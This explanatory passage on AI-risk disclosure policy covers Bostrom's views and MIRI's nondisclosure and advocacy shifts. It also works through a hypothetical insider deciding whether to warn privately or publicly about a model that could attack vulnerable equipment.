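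This is mainly an argument against disclosing methods. Bostrom was much less certain about openness on capabilities, which might worsen a race but would also help governments and the public prepare. He noted that a lab could tell only the audiences most likely to use the information well. He also saw a particular benefit in letting outsiders examine safety, because developers can fool themselves about it more easily than about capability. They can see when a model fails at a task, but an unsafe model may appear to work perfectly.

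The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, adopted a stricter policy. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI worried that a better theory of how to control AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could predict which ideas would do so. For example, researchers relied on probability theory when they developed programs that recognise cats, although the theory doesn't explain how to write one. MIRI's staff had also noticed that they avoided some lines of thought when they expected to publish, and thought more freely in closed meetings. The institute admitted that the policy would make it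 harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, executive director Nate Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was the theory, the difficulty of the problem or the way the team had carried out the work, but he didn't blame secrecy. Most of MIRI's research was still private by default.

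According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI decided in 2023 to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It did so partly because it had lost hope of finding a technical solution in time, and partly because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. In terms of the formula, MIRI had raised its estimate of the chance that a warning would change what people do.

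MIRI's old policy covered research results, which are closer to method disclosure, while its new campaign warns people about a danger. An organisation can consistently keep its results private and publicly warn about a danger, so this change doesn't mean that MIRI came to regard its old policy as a mistake. Kokotajlo's early proposals and Bostrom's paper are also compatible with doing both.

### Questions to ask, in order

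Pell should first ask how near the danger is, because that determines how long she can spend on everything else. With a lead of perhaps four months, she has time for one private report, but not for several in a row that take three months each. If an attack were likely next week, she might have to skip the private report and tell owners to disconnect the equipment.

Next, she should ask who can act on the warning. In this case, it is the equipment maker and a few agencies that can press it to make repairs, which favours restricted disclosure. A private report would achieve much less if millions of people had to change their own software.

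She can then work out the least detail that would get those people to act. A promise that 16 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul offers a reasonable test. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) explains that they agreed to be open with the public about how they manage risks, except where the added risk or the loss of commercial secrets would be out of proportion to the benefit. Pell can apply this test to each sentence she plans to write. In a report to the engineers, she would name the vulnerable equipment but leave out how Wexcombe trained the model.

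Finally, before going public, she should ask whether a narrower route has failed. She should decide what counts as failure before she sends the report, while she is still calm. For example, the route might count as failed if nobody has shown the test results to the equipment maker within a month.

The reason for a refusal matters too. If an independent evaluator repeats the insider's test and concludes that the danger is small, the insider may be the over-optimistic person in the unilateralist's curse, and should lower her estimate of what a warning is worth. If nobody has opened her report, she has learned nothing new about the danger, but she might reasonably cut her estimate of the chance that the recipients will act from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. On those numbers a public warning is the better choice, and in it she should tell owners what to inspect or disconnect and leave out the method.
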